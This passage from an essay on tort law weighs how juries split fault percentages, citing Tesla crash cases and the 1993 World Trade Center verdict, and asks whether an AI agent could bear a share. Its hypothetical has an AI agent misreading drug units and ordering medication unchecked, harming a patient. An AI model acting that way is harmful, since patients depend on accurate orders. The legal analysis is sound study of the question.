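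The Supreme Court said that appeal judges should change a division only if it falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement. American courts are similarly reluctant to replace a jury's percentages if the evidence could support them. Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to find McGee solely responsible, to order a new trial, or to cut the damages. It did not ask, in any of the motion's main headings, to be held liable for less than 33 per cent. A losing company usually has a better chance of showing that it shouldn't be liable at all than of getting its percentage reduced.

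Juries can also produce splits that many people would find strange. In 2005 a New York jury found the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, 68 per cent responsible for the 1993 bombing of its car park and the bombers 32 per cent. An appeals court upheld the division, but New York's highest court later dismissed the claim because the Port Authority had governmental immunity. The jurors may have thought that guarding the car park was the Port Authority's job, or they may have wanted the victims to be paid, and the percentages alone don't show which.

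There is too little evidence to know whether juries would treat AI pipelines consistently. A California jury cleared Tesla in 2023 over another fatal crash, but the facts and the alleged defect were different, so its verdict can't be compared directly with the one in Miami. To test consistency, researchers would have to give the same case to many juries. Courts could publish typical ranges for each party's share once they had enough decisions. Japanese judges and insurers already use tables of standard percentages for common traffic accidents, then adjust them for details such as speed. The tables make a division easier to predict and challenge, though they can't make it correct.

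### A share for the agent

Under the Restatement, jurors can't assign part of the responsibility to the AI agent itself, though they may want to. Percentages go only to persons whose legal responsibility has been established, and current law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person.

The rule affects how much the patient recovers. Suppose a jury assigned the agent 25 per cent of the responsibility and reduced everyone else's share in proportion. The developer would have 30 per cent, the pharmacy 22.5, the tool provider 15 and the clinician 7.5. Under several liability, with the tool provider insolvent, the patient would recover $600,000 instead of $800,000. The agent would in effect be a second defendant unable to pay, and companies would have a reason to describe their agents as independent.

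The Miami jury recorded what it believed about McGee, although he wasn't a defendant, and it could be argued that a jury should be free to do the same with an agent. But the claimants could sue McGee, and had already settled with him. An agent has no money or insurance, and it acted only because someone built it and someone else put it to work.

Tort law's treatment of employers is a better model. When an employer is liable only because of an employee's carelessness, the two count as one party and receive a single percentage of responsibility. A court could treat the agent and the pharmacy the same way if the pharmacy is liable for the agent's acts. If the developer is also liable for those acts, the judge could leave the agent off the verdict form and ask jurors to compare what each company did. For example, the developer might have released a model that misread units, and the pharmacy might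 have let it order drugs without a check.
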